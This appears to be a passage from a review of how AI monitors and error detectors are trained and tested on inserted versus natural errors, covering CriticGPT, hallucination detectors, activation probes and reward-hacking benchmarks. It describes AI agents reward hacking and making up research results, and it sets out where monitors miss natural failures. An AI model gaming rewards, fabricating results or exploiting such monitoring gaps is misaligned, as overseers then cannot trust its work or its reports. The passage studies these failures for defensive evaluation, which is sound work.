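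*Fact over Fiction* (2026) recounts a similar dispute in machine translation. Researchers in 2021 trained detectors on fluent but deliberately false translations, and others objected in 2023 that real failures are fundamentally different. A real failure may repeat a phrase over and over or be unrelated to the source sentence.

### Bugs inserted into code

People can make subtler edits than rules can. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also ran an existing AI critic on the code and were asked to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. To check for obvious traces of editing, the researchers trained classifiers to recognise altered code, which was difficult for small models.

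The monitor, CriticGPT, writes comments on the code instead of giving a score. Contractors ranked several critiques of each program with an inserted bug, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT by reinforcement learning. The inserted bug made ranking easier because contractors knew at least one error that a critique should mention, whereas with ordinary code they may not know whether a critique has missed something serious. Contractors agreed with one another more often on code with inserted bugs.

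McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on new inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. Part of this gap may be because people found the natural bugs easier, possibly because a person had already caught every bug in that set. Neither test measures how well CriticGPT does on natural bugs that people overlook.

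Some evidence on harder natural errors is less encouraging. The researchers collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and asked contractors to pick the one that worked. Comments from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

Still, the inserted bugs helped, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both sets in an automated evaluation by GPT-4. But a version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's. A search procedure that made the critic comment on more parts of the code recovered much of the lost completeness but also produced more false complaints.

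### Inserted and natural errors in 2026

Developers still insert errors, for much the same reasons as in 2019. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural hallucinations (fluent but unsupported statements) are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. When developers insert an error, they know exactly where it is. *HAD* (2025), which presents a family of detectors trained largely on synthetic hallucinations, acknowledges that such data cannot capture the full variety of natural ones.

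In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) give one of the clearest tests of whether a detector trained on edited text can find real errors. They studied peer review, where a reviewer might claim that a paper lacks a comparison it contains. They listed such errors in detail and had a language model insert them into human-written reviews, in sentences where each type would sound natural. A second check discarded edits that had not changed the meaning. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on altered reviews from the ICLR conference and tested it on reviews from NeurIPS.

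On altered NeurIPS reviews, the detector's F1 score was 0.86 for whole reviews and 0.93 for single sentences. The researchers also searched 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews by hand and found 20 genuine errors. The detector caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If each error was in a different review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its alarms were correct. Some false alarms came from reviews that quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper under review, a case the edits had not covered.

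The result is useful for an editor who has time to check 270 reviews but not all 1,161. But the test included only 20 genuine errors, so the detector could still be missing up to 14% of such errors. Human reviewers made those errors, while the detector is meant for reviews written with AI help, so the test does not show how well it detects a language model's own errors.

Lin and colleagues also tested the detector on errors that two other language models had inserted. Its F1 score changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so it had not just learned one model's editing style. However, all three models worked from the same list of errors, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector finds errors that are not on the list.

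*HALLMARK* (2026) tested tools that check whether a cited paper exists as described. GPT-5.1 got a detection score of 0.85 on real references that somebody had altered and 0.66 on false references that a language model had written. A second checker also scored higher on the altered references. The benchmark's developers found no obvious difference between synthetic and real entries in features such as title length, but they had only about 5 to 20 real entries of each type and say this doesn't prove the two are equivalent.

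The gap is larger in *GridAnchor* (2026), a monitor for messages between AI agents that manage an energy system. Its developers scored it by AUPRC, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the monitor catches more of the errors. Random guessing would score about the same as the share of messages that are wrong. *GridAnchor* scored 0.846 on errors that the researchers had injected and the further errors these caused, but 0.457 when the agents' natural hallucinations also counted as errors. Counting them raised the share of wrong messages from 3.7% to 9.1%, which by itself tends to raise the score, so the monitor must have been far worse at finding natural errors.

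The ranking of monitors also changed. On the injected errors alone, a rival monitor that looks for unusual messages scored 0.837, too close to rank the two monitors. With the natural errors included, the rival scored 0.489 and came out ahead.

### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

A probe takes very little compute to run, but it needs training data, usually conversations that another language model writes on request. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. The tests used 14 separate datasets, including medical transcripts and chatbot logs.

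The table gives the average AUROC with 590 training conversations. Each range covers the four models that wrote them.

| What the probe detects | Writer knew only the concept | Writer also had a description of the test conversations | Probe trained on the test collections themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 | At least 0.98 |
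| Reply follows the instruction | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.98 |

The last column shows that the activations contain the necessary information, so the shortfall comes from the synthetic text. Adding more of this text did not always help, and with one writer the instruction probe's score fell from 0.78 with 80 conversations to 0.71 with 590. It helped more to describe the conversations that the monitor would be used on, just as it helps to choose fog severities based on the roads where a car will drive.

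Instruction-following is harder to monitor because a model can fail at it in unrelated ways. It might refuse a harmless request, contradict a document it was given, or repeat its previous answer after the user has supplied new information. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the others. On synthetic conversations, the median AUROC was 0.98 for high stakes, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instructions. On examples from the same sources as the test collections, it was 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. A developer who tested probes only on synthetic text would therefore overestimate how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of failure.

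Even these tests do not closely reflect natural behaviour. Many of the "real" conversations are constructed pairs, in which one reply follows the instruction and the other is, for example, a standard refusal. The model with the probe also reads replies it did not write, and a probe that recognises a bad reply in someone else's text may not detect that the model is about to write one.

Probes for hallucinations have a similar problem, as *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports. The paper recommends training or tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and comparing it with naive classifiers that use simple features of the training set. That comparison is the text equivalent of comparing an image monitor with a plain sharpness meter.

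### Getting the model to make its own errors

Developers can avoid writing errors by putting a model in a situation where it is likely to fail. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages. They then put the questions to 24 language models without the passages, so the models had to rely on memory and often got facts wrong. GPT-4o, which had the passage, marked the false words in each answer.

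This produced 63,792 training examples in 14 languages, and labelling them with GPT-4o cost about $535. The researchers estimate that having people label a much smaller dataset of the same kind cost about $3,000. On 100 English examples, GPT-4o's marks overlapped 71% with the combined marks of three people, while the marks of pairs of people overlapped 77% on average. The researchers report that detectors trained on the data transferred well to other benchmarks.

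Removing the passage corrupts the input drastically, so this method is closer to the image method than to FactCC. The models make the errors themselves, but in an artificial situation. Belikova and Rykov (2026), who both worked on the dataset, class such errors as "semi-natural" in *Mycelium* and warn that they overrepresent whatever kind of failure the situation provokes. The shop's assistant is given the kettle's document, so it will more often fail by misreading it. A monitor trained on failures of memory may have had few examples of misreading to learn from.

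Developers can also train a model to misbehave. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary examples and another entirely on examples of reward hacking, then trained a monitor on the activations of both. They applied the monitor to versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples. It had not seen these versions before, but their hacks came from the same collection as the ones it was trained on, so success on them would not show that it recognises a trick that a model discovers for itself.

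Natural examples of reward hacking are hard to collect. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers looked for them in the work of AI agents that carry out research. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and early experiments turned up only a few types of hack, such as making up results. The researchers therefore inserted many types of hack into other transcripts. Their benchmark has 128 transcripts with inserted hacks and 41 with natural ones.

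Anyone who tests a monitor on this benchmark should report results for the inserted and natural cases separately. A monitor that catches 122 of the inserted cases and 20 of the natural ones has an overall catch rate of 84%, but it misses more than half of the hacks that agents committed. With only 41 natural cases, the catch rate for that group is also uncertain. If a monitor catches 33 of them, or 80%, its true catch rate for hacks like these could plausibly be from 66% to 90%.
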